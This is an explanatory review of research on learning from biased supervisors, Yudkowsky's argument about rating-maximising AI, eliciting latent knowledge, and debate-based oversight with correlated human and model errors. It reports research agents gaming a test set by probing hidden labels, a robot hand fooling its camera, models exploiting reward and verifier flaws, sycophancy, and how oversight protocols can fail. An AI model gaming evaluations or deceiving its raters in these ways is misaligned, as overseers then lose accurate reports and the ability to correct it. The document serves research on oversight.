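The comparison makes the agents' methods look somewhat better than they are. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test set. They picked lucky random seeds, and they worked out some hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The best method also worked on two new datasets, for checking mathematics and code, after the researchers adjusted only its settings, which is stronger evidence than the original comparison. A second method worked on mathematics but failed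 on code. It relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before fine-tuning, which were much less accurate on code.

One of the agents' methods reached a PGR of 0.78 by estimating the supervisor's errors without any correct labels. It first prompts the strong model, before fine-tuning, to choose between two responses, using several prompts and both orders of the responses. The average result serves as a prior probability that each response is better. The method then estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of example, based on features such as the supervisor's confidence and how much the strong model's answers vary between prompts. Bayes' rule combines the two:

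$$P(\text{truth} \mid \text{label}) \propto P(\text{label} \mid \text{truth}, \text{features}) \times P(\text{truth} \mid \text{strong model}).$$

Suppose the strong model gives response A only a 20% chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses A. On one kind of example, the supervisor chooses A 90% of the time when A is better and 10% of the time when it is worse. The probability that A is better then rises to 69%, so the label outweighs the strong model's estimate. On another kind, the supervisor still chooses A 90% of the time when it is better, but also 60% of the time when it is worse, so the probability rises only to 27%. The student trains on these probabilities. The method then uses the student's predictions to estimate the supervisor's error rates again, and repeats this process twice.

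Because the method has no correct labels, it estimates the supervisor's error rates largely from disagreements with the strong model. If the strong model makes the same errors as Ben on double negatives, the method will rate Ben as reliable on them.

The prior also limited this method when Wen and colleagues tried it on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.0. The model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels, and the best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they didn't draw out the model's knowledge well enough, since they only asked for a one-letter choice and never let the model reason first.

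Another method reached 0.93 by using consistency. It looks for a pattern in the strong model's activations that could represent which response is better, and gives more weight to examples where this pattern agrees with the supervisor. It then adjusts the student to have confident preferences that stay the same when the two responses are swapped. This can remove careless errors, such as a habit of choosing whichever response comes first, but it may not remove a false rule that is applied consistently, such as Ben's.

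### Supervisors with different mistakes

Other supervisors can supply the missing information if they make different mistakes. The correlation that Goel and colleagues found suggests choosing supervisors whose errors differ from the student's. But they didn't test whether choosing such a supervisor would help, or whether several supervisors that also differ from one another would help more.

Using several supervisors helps less when they share more of their errors. A majority vote among three independent supervisors helps as much as having Ada label everything three times, which raised her accuracy from 80% to about 90%. If all three are still 80% accurate but misjudge the same 10% of questions and err independently on the rest, the majority is right only 87% of the time. Even a hundred such supervisors could not exceed 90%, because they would all be wrong on the shared 10%.

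Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested a simple version by training only on questions where two weak teachers agreed. Compared with training on randomly chosen questions, this raised the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student's general-knowledge score from 74.7% to 76.7%, but lowered the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 student's from 86.0% to 85.1%. Filtering by agreement removes errors that only one teacher makes but keeps errors they share.

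Shared mistakes also bias models that grade other models. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge open-ended answers without an answer key, and each gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after controlling for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen2.5 judge rated a small Qwen2.5 model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Judges that make different mistakes may become harder to find, since more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. A preliminary analysis suggested that even using a different network design may not be enough to avoid this similarity.

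Li and Cai explain why disagreement can't reveal an error that all the supervisors share. Suppose two supervisors estimate a quantity as 7 and 9. If the truth is 8, their errors are −1 and +1. If the truth is 5, their errors are +2 and +4. The supervisors disagree by 2 in both cases. In general, adding any amount to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all the answers unchanged. We therefore can't distinguish the cases even with the supervisors' answers to unlimited unlabelled questions.

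This matters even for someone who only wants to decide how much to trust each supervisor. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the best student comes from giving two supervisors weights of 5/8 and 3/8. In another world where each supervisor gives the same answers as in the first, the best weights are 3/8 and 5/8.

### What a few correct labels can do

Correct labels can settle such questions, and it may take surprisingly few of them. For linear students and squared error, Li and Cai prove that $n$ clean labels are enough to choose the weights of $m$ supervisors with an expected loss of at most

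$$\frac{v^2(m-1)}{n}$$

compared with the best possible weights, where $v^2$ is a bound on the average squared label for any input. With five supervisors, $v^2 = 1$ and 400 clean labels, the expected loss is at most 0.01. The number of features the student uses doesn't appear in the formula, because the clean labels only have to choose among mixtures of existing supervisors, not teach the task.

Even the best mixture may be wrong. The weights add up to one, so an error that every supervisor makes enters every mixture at full size. A student that can represent that error will learn it, whatever the weights are. Removing it would require using the clean labels to correct the student's answers directly, which these guarantees don't cover.

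For the same reason, weak supervisors stop being useful once there are enough clean labels. Suppose the clean labels have a noise variance of 1, the task effectively has 1,000 unknowns, and the best mixture of five supervisors has an avoidable error of 0.1. In a Gaussian version of Li and Cai's model, the advantage of choosing among the supervisors disappears at around 10,000 clean labels. Beyond that point, training on clean labels alone can do better. Li and Cai's experiments all used synthetic data, so these figures are only a guide to how the errors scale.

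Clean labels can also show which weak labels are safe to keep. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a small set of them to choose the cutoff for their trust scores. If $n$ clean examples pass a given cutoff and a fraction $\hat r$ of the weak labels on them are wrong, then for a cutoff fixed in advance the true error rate is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

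At 95% confidence, the second term is about 4 percentage points with 1,000 cleanly labeled examples and 12 points with 100. With only 100, the rule therefore can't guarantee an error rate below 10%, even if all the weak labels on those examples are correct. In the reported test, the rule kept 16% of the weak labels, and their error rate stayed below the 10% target.

An average error rate can hide a systematic mistake on a rare kind of question. If 1% of questions contain a double negative and Ben gets all of those wrong, they add only one percentage point to his error rate. A random sample of 100 questions has a 37% chance of containing no double negatives, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. Li and Cai show that such gaps in coverage can account for most of the cost of clean labels. Someone who suspects that Ben has trouble with double negatives can do much better by getting correct answers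 to 20 questions that contain them than by checking hundreds of random questions.

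## Does tolerance of label noise make biased human ratings safe?

To check a supervisor like Ben, someone needs to suspect where he is weak and have a few correct answers. People who rate the work of a system more capable than themselves may have neither. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that training a very powerful AI on such ratings would be fatal. He made the argument in item 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that AI much smarter than people will kill everyone. Critics reply that neural networks tolerate a great deal of label noise, so biased ratings should make a system only slightly worse.

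### Item 20

Yudkowsky starts from the claim that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". Whatever best predicts their ratings must therefore predict the errors too, including the high scores that people give to things that fool them. If a system learned the ratings perfectly and then maximised them perfectly, he concludes, the raters would die. The argument has four premises:

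1. Raters' errors follow a pattern that a capable learner can predict.
2. Training teaches the system the ratings people actually give, not the ones they would give if they made no mistakes.
3. The system searches for whatever will get the highest rating.
4. Some of the highest-rated options within its reach are disastrous.

The fourth premise draws on item 18, where Yudkowsky points out that a system can also get a high reward by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the people who hand it out.

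Average accuracy is a poor measure of this danger. Suppose one plan in a million is terrible but looks better to raters than any other, and they judge the rest correctly. A system that picks the best-rated of 100 random plans will choose a terrible one about 0.01% of the time. If it picks from ten million, it will choose a terrible one more than 99.99% of the time, even though the raters are just as accurate.

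In the written dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), Eli Tyre asked the alignment researcher John Wentworth why a slightly inaccurate reward model would be catastrophic. Wentworth answered that it wouldn't be if it were only slightly inaccurate everywhere, but he worries that in some situations ratings are very far from what people want. As a mild example, he described a day at a theme park where queues take up 95% of the time but only about 30% of what the visitor remembers, so a rating given afterwards reflects something quite different from the actual day.

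In item 20, Yudkowsky argues that things would go wrong even if training produced a system that wants high ratings. He doesn't expect it to, because he argues in item 16 that training on a goal doesn't make a system pursue that goal, just as evolution selected humans for passing on their genes without making them care about it. Evidence that models don't pursue high ratings counts against the third premise, but it wouldn't reassure Yudkowsky, who expects such models to want something else just as dangerous.

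### The argument from noisy digits

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (Davis, 2024) presents the dispute as a dialogue between the pessimist Doomimir and the optimist Simplicia. Doomimir argues that because raters make mistakes, training favours systems that model how the rewards are produced over systems that adopt the goal the raters intended. Simplicia finds this philosophically plausible but can't reconcile it with the experiments on handwritten digits, where networks learned well from twenty noisy labels for every clean one. Extrapolating from those experiments, she would expect biased ratings to cause a small loss of performance, not death. She isn't sure the extrapolation is valid, and she allows that both results might be possible for different kinds of system.

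In the comments on Davis's post, one reader cited OpenAI's weak-to-strong results, in which stronger students did better with the same weak teacher. The reader later clarified that this showed only that item 20 was not an *obvious* cause of death, and that labelling mistakes could still make some things go badly wrong.

Wentworth defended Doomimir's position in the comments. He pointed out that even in the digit experiments with lopsided errors, the correct label was always at least tied for the most common. When it was tied, accuracy dropped from nearly 90% to about 50%. Item 20 concerns cases where the raters' most common answer is wrong, and the experiment suggests that a network will learn the wrong answer in those cases. Wentworth added that he didn't consider the experiment very relevant either way.

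The other commenter objected that an error can be regular and easy to describe without being the most common label. If 40% of the 1s in a dataset are labelled "7", the pattern is simple, yet it hardly lowers accuracy. Wentworth replied that the network does learn the pattern, but that this changes only its probabilities, not its top answer. The commenter then noted that measured accuracy had fallen faster than this explanation predicts, since the top answer shouldn't change until the wrong label is as common as the right one. Limited data probably explains the faster drop.

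Wentworth is right that the noise experiments don't cover mistakes that most raters share. But the experiments don't confirm item 20 either, because a digit classifier never searches for images that would fool its labellers.

The weak-to-strong results are more relevant because a small model's errors follow a pattern. Wentworth estimated from OpenAI's charts that a typical weak model answered 60% of the language questions correctly, and that the student disagreed with about 10% of its correct answers and repeated about 70% of its wrong ones. The student was therefore wrong on about 6% + 28% = 34% of all questions, and Wentworth attributed the 28 points to copying.

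Another commenter replied that this assumes the student would otherwise have known every answer. When Goel and colleagues later left out the questions that the strong model couldn't learn, students repeated only a little over a quarter of the supervisor's mistakes. So Wentworth's estimate is probably too high, although the confidence loss helped those students.

### Two kinds of generalization

An older question about what a system learns from human labels underlies this exchange. In the 2015 post *Two Kinds of Generalization*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano compared two systems for labelling videos. One predicts which label a person would assign. The other has its own model of how descriptions correspond to videos, similar to a person's, and uses it to find the description that fits.

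The two systems agree on ordinary videos. But suppose a video shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple. If people would take the money, the first system labels the video "apple", while the second labels it as text. If a powerful search used the first system to find the videos most likely to be labelled "apple", it would therefore turn up bribes and threats.

Christiano suggested that a search for the simplest computer program would tend to find the first kind of system, while a search for the smallest circuit would tend to find the second. A short program can start a very long computation, such as a simulation of a person, but a circuit needs parts for every step. A neural network that answers in a single pass is more like a circuit, but this argument for the second kind is weaker than it was in 2015 because models that reason at length before they answer are less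 like circuits.

### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu developed the problem further in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and has learned to predict what the security camera will show. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, people watching the video would believe the diamond was safe, but the AI might represent the theft internally because doing so helps it predict events.

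To find out what the AI knows, its developers train another part of it, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People provide the labels by watching the video and working out the answer. The developers hope for an honest reporter, which translates what the AI represents into an answer. They might instead get a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

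Training can't favour the honest reporter on the basis of the labels alone. If $m(x)$ is the distribution of human answers to question $x$ and $q(x)$ is the reporter's distribution, the reporter's expected loss on that question is

$$H\big(m(x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(m(x)\,\|\,q(x)\big).$$

The first term is the randomness in the human answers, which no reporter can remove. The second measures how far the reporter's probabilities are from the human ones, and is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. A perfect simulator matches them everywhere, so it has the lowest possible loss. The honest reporter has a higher loss wherever people tend to be wrong.

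Suppose 90% of people say the diamond is safe after a certain kind of tampering, and the honest reporter gives "safe" a probability of 1%. The second term of its loss is about 3.8, roughly ten times what it would be if the reporter had given "safe" a probability of 50%. Each such example pushes the reporter strongly towards the human mistake.

Removing these examples would not be enough to favor either reporter, because both fit the correct labels equally well. The result would then depend on which reporter is easier to learn.

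Christiano, Cotra and Xu worried that the simulator would be easier to learn than the honest reporter. As an AI grows more capable, its internal representation may become harder to translate into human terms, while the people being simulated stay the same. But a simulator has to redo a person's reasoning, whereas an honest reporter can reuse work the AI has already done, so penalising computation might favour honesty. They could also describe cases where translation would take more computation than simulation, so they didn't consider the problem solved.

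Developers could also train on the examples they are most confident about and hope that the student generalizes well to the rest. *Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, 2023) tested this approach, using 69 pairs of datasets to see how reward models behave on data that differs from their training data. By default, the models tended to prefer responses that resembled ordinary internet text, rather than learning to judge whether a response followed the user's instructions. So clean labels don't guarantee that a model becomes an honest reporter, and it may not become a human simulator either.

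### What favours the honest answer

Real training runs don't find the best possible fit to the labels. In the comments, Simplicia stresses that language models get most of their abilities from pretraining and that fine-tuning changes them only a little. If a model can already tell whether a statement is true, using that ability may be easier to learn than modeling its raters in detail. Limited data may also help, as it may have for OpenAI's larger students.

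One commenter thought early stopping could probably keep stronger students from getting worse under the same weak teacher. Developers would need similar tasks with reliable labels to find the right moment to stop. The commenter also expected progress to level off, because stronger students would have to stop so early. The outcome depends on whether scale speeds up learning the task more than learning the errors.

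Wentworth argued that pretraining should also make raters' weaknesses easy to learn, because the internet is full of evidence about what persuades, flatters and deceives people. He said that people who train language models had told him that larger models exploit rater mistakes more. Simplicia asked for details, which is reasonable because an anecdote can't show whether the models were exploiting people or just flaws in a reward model.

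She also asked why GPT-4 never tried to bribe or threaten its raters, even though it could describe doing so. Wentworth answered that this wouldn't work. He recalled a Boy Scouts exercise in which each person had to talk a partner into opening a closed fist. Threats and empty promises failed. As he remembered it, only two people succeeded: one handed over a dollar, and Wentworth tricked his partner into thinking the exercise had ended. Training rewards what works on raters, so the absence of threats is weak evidence that a model hasn't learned subtler tricks.

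### Right answers behind wrong ones

Several experiments have shown that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained linear probes to read the correct answer from the models' activations.

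The probes usually still found the correct answer when the model gave Bob's wrong one, especially in the middle layers. Measured by how well the probes separated true statements from false ones, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between contexts where the model answered truthfully and those where it didn't. It recovered 75% on questions harder than the ones used to train the probe.

Training gave these models an incentive to retain the right answers, because they still had to give them whenever Bob wasn't mentioned. A student whose raters always make the same mistake gets no such incentive. Its knowledge of the truth from pretraining might survive, or further training might overwrite it. The probes on OpenAI's students are more encouraging, since correct answers became easier to read from the activations after training on weak labels alone.

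In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt studied errors that a model picks up from its prompt. They showed language models a series of examples with wrong labels and then asked a new question of the same kind. Answers decoded from the early layers were about as accurate with wrong examples as with right ones, but in later layers accuracy fell if the examples were wrong. They traced part of this drop to components that copied false labels from the prompt, and switching these off reduced it. The experiment involved no fine-tuning, so it shows only that a model can compute something close to the right answer first and override it afterwards.

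Researchers can therefore sometimes use a probe to recover the truth from a model that has learned to give its raters' answers. But the probe also needs labels, and if these come from the same mistaken raters, it may find the model's representation of what people believe instead of what is true. Mallen and colleagues could rule this out because they knew the correct answers.

### Learning the error, acting on it, and disaster

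Item 20 combines three claims that need separate evidence. The best supported is that capable students learn their raters' systematic errors. Chong and colleagues' model learned crowd workers' mistakes, and students in OpenAI's tests hardly improved on their supervisors when the errors were easy to imitate. Any model trained on a large share of human writing has probably also learned many common misconceptions before anyone rates its answers.

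Whether the student acts on the error is less clear, partly because "acting" can mean two things. The student might repeat a mistake when asked the relevant question, and the same experiments show that it does. Or it might steer towards situations where its raters will be fooled. In 2017, a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback hovered between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to grasp the ball. Simplicia objects that this system had learned everything from reinforcement, without pretraining. But pretrained language models have since learned to exploit planted flaws in verifiers, so pretraining alone doesn't prevent this behavior.

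Raters who reason well can still reward misleading behavior if they see only part of what a system does. Emmons and colleagues study this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a theoretical paper that Emmons discusses in an interview with Filan (2024), *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. They prove that, under certain conditions, the policy that gets the best ratings must make its work look better than it is, spend effort on making a good impression, or both. For example, a program that hides its error messages can get a better rating than one that shows them.

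None of this shows that the student aims for high ratings. Reinforcement strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, so a model can learn to flatter people without looking for new ways to raise its score. Simplicia compares this to a person who avoids heroin because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would reinforce the habit. Tyre expects training to reinforce a mixture of doing what is good and doing what looks good. Wentworth, by contrast, expects a capable AI to have a roughly human concept of happiness but to aim at the rating process instead.

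Experiments on older models couldn't show which of these views was right. According to the Cold Takes appendices to *Without specific countermeasures*, this was because those models lacked the creativity and awareness of their own situation to game their training. Today's models are far more capable, so their behaviour is better evidence, but a model that earns high ratings honestly can look the same as one that earns them strategically.

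The claim of catastrophe has the least evidence behind it. It requires a system that searches hard enough to find the rare cases where ratings are disastrously wrong, and is powerful enough to bring them about before anyone can correct it. Even without such a search, small error rates are somewhat concerning. If each important decision had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being fatal, the chance of at least one fatal decision in a million would be about 63%. But one commenter on Davis's post doubted that the errors would be independent, since a system that reviews its own decisions should notice when one is wildly out of line with the rest. For such a system, whether its settled goals are right matters more than the chance of an isolated error.

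Simplicia points to experiments as a reason for hope. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write summaries that a reward model would score highly. As they let the model move further from its original behaviour, people at first liked the summaries more and then less, even though the reward model's score kept rising. Developers could see this failure and limit the training in response. Wentworth objects that people also judged the final summaries, so the experiment couldn't detect any flaw that people would miss.

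A disaster could also happen even if no system maximises its ratings. Simplicia concedes that a civilization that handed all its thinking to machines that tend not to report problems might eventually be destroyed by a problem nobody had heard about. This version needs only ordinary sycophancy, widespread reliance on AI and a failure to check. Sycophancy already exists, which makes this version easier to believe than the one in item 20, but people would also have more time to notice what was going wrong.

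## What do oversight schemes assume about human error?

Oversight protocols are procedures that help people or weaker models judge the work of a more capable system. Many of them ask a human judge questions, and an obvious way to make the answers more reliable is to ask each question several times. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time, independently on each vote. A majority of 101 votes is then right about 98% of the time. If the judge is instead always wrong on the same 40% of questions, the majority is still right only 60% of the time. Both judges have the same average accuracy, so we can't tell from accuracy alone how much repetition will help.

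### A fixed allowance for mistakes

In debate, one of the best-known protocols, two AI systems argue for opposing answers. Each attacks the weak points in the other's case until the dispute comes down to a question simple enough for a person to judge. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate in 2018, considers what happens if people get some of those questions wrong.

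He models the human as a random function

$$H : X \to \Delta Y,$$

which takes a question from the set $X$ and returns a probability for each possible answer in $Y$. Each time the protocol asks, it draws a new answer from those probabilities.

A debate is a shortcut for a much longer procedure $M$, which would ask the human a huge number of small questions and combine the answers. Debate can be trusted only if $M$ would give a safe result when run in full. To do so, $M$ has to work around the human's systematic errors by using other questions, which Irving thinks is a demanding requirement. He therefore adds a separate assumption that the human is wrong on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the questions in some distribution $\mu$, although nobody knows which ones.

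He changes the rules of debate to use this assumption. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of $\mu$ and replace the human's answers to them with any others. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that still works after Bob's replacements.

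Suppose Ben is the judge, $\epsilon$ is 5%, and 2% of questions contain a double negative. Bob can reject all of Ben's answers to those questions, so Alice has to make her case without them. But if 20% of questions contain a double negative, as in Ben's original 1,000, his errors exceed $\epsilon$ and the guarantee no longer applies.

The choice of $\mu$ matters just as much. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but the debaters influence which questions reach the judge, and training could lead them to steer every debate toward questions in that 1%. Developers can run the trained debaters to find out which questions the debates produce, but they still have to assume that people answer those questions correctly.

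Bob's list of rejected questions would also be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Whenever a question comes up, Cliff decides whether to reject the human's answer, and the protocol resets him afterward so that his decisions stay consistent. Sampling questions from $\mu$ shows whether he rejects too many. However, Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance.

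In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set $\epsilon$, since many of the important questions have no ground truth to compare with the human's answers. Irving suggested that developers could sometimes get more accurate answers by giving larger and more expert teams more time, and use these to estimate the ordinary judge's error rate. He also suggested raising $\epsilon$ until the system stops making useful progress, then lowering it a little.

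Irving admits that the latter option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate that the system has the resources to guard against, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong. If that rate is 3% and people err on 5% of questions, the protocol guarantees nothing. Expert teams provide better evidence, but they can't reveal mistakes they share with the judge.

Dai also wondered which questions have arguments robust enough to survive Bob's rejections. He imagined a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops running, with an oracle for such questions in place of the human. The answers relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so Bob could reject every relevant answer and leave Alice with none to use. Dai wasn't sure how far the analogy applies.

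In a newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 50 do, a single misjudged paper could reverse the conclusion, so Bob can object. If she says that 66 do and the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Checking one of the 66 at random then exposes her with a probability of more than a quarter.

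This rule makes a few scattered misjudgements less dangerous. But a judge who misreads every paper that uses a certain statistical method could still get the majority wrong, and the protocol has no separate way to check the judge's answers.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) states the assumptions about human error as two numbers: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Each application needs values for both, so Dai's question comes up again.

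### Judges who have seen the model's answer

People who check an AI system's work often know its answer before they begin. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied whether this causes systematic errors. They started by reanalyzing an encouraging result from Bowman and colleagues (2022), who had found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that techniques such as cross-examining the model had helped.

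On MMLU, a set of factual multiple-choice questions, participants averaged 4.5 turns of conversation with the model before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They did best when they didn't talk to the model at all. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model, but not on questions about long stories.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that on MMLU, people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose someone knows 30% of the answers and the model is right 60% of the time on every kind of question. Together they get 30% + 70% × 60% = 72%, which is higher than either scores alone, without the person having to spot any of the model's mistakes. The advantage over the model alone shrinks as the model improves. However, the reanalysis doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless, because harder questions may have led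 to longer conversations.

For their own experiments, the researchers chose questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language) that few participants could answer unaided. Each question had two possible answers, and the model answered 75% of the questions correctly.

In the preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after talking to GPT-3.5. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This group was 73% accurate, while the others were 69% accurate, significantly worse than the model alone.

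In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4 for checking its answer. The group with suggestions was 73% accurate and the other group 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After about 16 hours of research each, participants did no better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

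The research also made participants more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Many took the absence of contradicting evidence as confirmation. Experts thought only 39% of the suggestions on questions GPT-4 had got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

The average accuracies don't show how well people did when the model was wrong. In an extended version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report enough about the preliminary experiment to work this out. Each participant got one question on which the model was wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly.

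| Judge | All questions | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Participants, both groups | 71% | about 82% | about 38% |

Participants caught some of the model's mistakes, unlike a judge who accepts everything, but they were less accurate than a coin toss on the questions the model got wrong. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had argued for the right answer when the participant asked. Reading arguments for both sides improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

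These experiments used lay judges, simple protocols and models from 2023, so they provide little evidence about debate between today's systems. A more recent test, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), was more encouraging. Its 507 participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, but questioning a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one of the answers did not improve it.

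Even 58% isn't far above chance. A weighted vote raised the accuracy of groups of human judges from 46% to 65%. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes further experiments of this kind, such as weighting ratings by the rater's confidence and letting raters discuss their preferences first. But discussion may backfire. In Carro and colleagues' panels of similar judges, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a wrong minority switched to the correct one.

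### Mistakes that survive review

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Irving and two colleagues consider a case where AI agents do much of the research needed to decide whether the next generation of agents is safe, and people review the results. They assume that the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything, but training on human approval still removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

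For example, suppose 10% of the agents' papers contain an obvious mistake, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and another 2% contain a subtle one, which they catch 10% of the time. If training reduces each kind of mistake by the share that reviewers catch, obvious mistakes fall to 1% of papers and subtle ones to 1.8%. Reviewers caught 77% of all mistakes before training, but catch only 39% of those that remain afterward.

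The papers have still improved, because the share with an undetected mistake has fallen from 2.8% to 1.7%. But the share in which reviewers find a mistake has fallen from 9.2% to 1.1%, so anyone who judges progress by what reviewers find will greatly overestimate it. The outcome would be worse if training also taught the agents new ways to make flawed papers look correct, as happens when a student learns to exploit errors in its reward.

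The agents may also make mistakes that a reviewer would not expect from a person. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested for scheming. In most sciences, later work exposes errors that reviewers missed, but a wrong safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people will combine the results. Agents with the same weights and training data may make the same mistakes, and even correct papers can share an assumption that turns out to be false. Suppose we initially think there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the risk falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and after reading them we still think there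 is a 10% chance that this theory is wrong and the papers are uninformative. The risk is then about 5%.

One reply is that people will know AI research contains errors and will trust it less. The main harm would then be lost productivity rather than false confidence, because thousands of AI papers would count for only as much as a few good human ones. That seems plausible for careful readers, but to decide how much less to trust the research, they need some idea of how many errors there are and how much they overlap. Another reply is that testers can list the situations that matter and measure whether their tests have covered them. This would make part of the work easier to check, though someone still has to decide what belongs on the list.

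Most of the remedies Bowkis and colleagues propose are research projects. One is to map the assumptions that different pieces of evidence share, using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertainties depend on each other. Another is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check properly. A second agent would test the condensed version by trying to predict the original conclusions from it. They also suggest an exercise in which one team uses an agent to hide errors in a set of papers and another team tries to find them. Debate and similar protocols could help by breaking the work into easier judgements, but existing protocols have no good way to recombine answers whose uncertainties are correlated.

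### How many votes is a panel worth?

There is already good evidence that language models share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\phi$, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

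$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}.$$

For the nine models this comes to 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above $1/\phi$, or about 2.6.

The panel was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel whose members made errors independently. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, and many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of these errors may be differences of interpretation. By the same measure, though, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on Kohli's three datasets, while the models were worth 2.2 to 2.5.

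Models also make similar errors on other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

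A panel of evaluators with highly correlated biases can be misleading as well as wasteful, because averaging makes its scores much more stable but leaves them almost as biased. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their judgements reduces the random noise to 29% of one evaluator's, but reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would.

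Choosing models from different families does little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used probes to read 15 models' judgements of true and false claims from their activations. With one kind of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share was no lower for pairs from different families.

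### Measuring a judge's errors

Average accuracy hides how often judges err on each kind of question and how strongly their errors correlate, so anyone who proposes an oversight scheme should report these too. Developers can measure both on tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge but ordinary raters can't, or research problems that scientists solved after the AI's training cutoff.

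Gorbett and colleagues give the relation between error rates and overlap. If two judges are wrong on fractions $w_1$ and $w_2$ of the questions, the fraction that both get wrong is

$$b = w_1 w_2 + \phi\sqrt{w_1(1-w_1)\,w_2(1-w_2)}.$$

Two judges with error rates of 10% and 5% can have very different values of $b$. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of questions, but if the better judge errs only on questions the other also gets wrong, both are wrong on 5%. Counting how often both judges are wrong gives $b$, and the formula then gives $\phi$.

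The same formula works for two answers from one judge to the same question, provided the judge doesn't remember the first answer. Ada and Ben both have an error rate of 20%. Ada would be wrong both times on 4% of questions, which gives a correlation of 0, and Ben would be wrong both times on 20%, which gives a correlation of 1.

Comparing one judge's repeated answers with answers from different judges shows whether it is more useful to ask the same judge again or to add judges. If errors have a correlation of 0.8 across one judge's repeated answers and 0.2 across different judges, asking the same judge repeatedly can never be worth more than 1.25 independent votes, while adding judges can bring the total close to 5.

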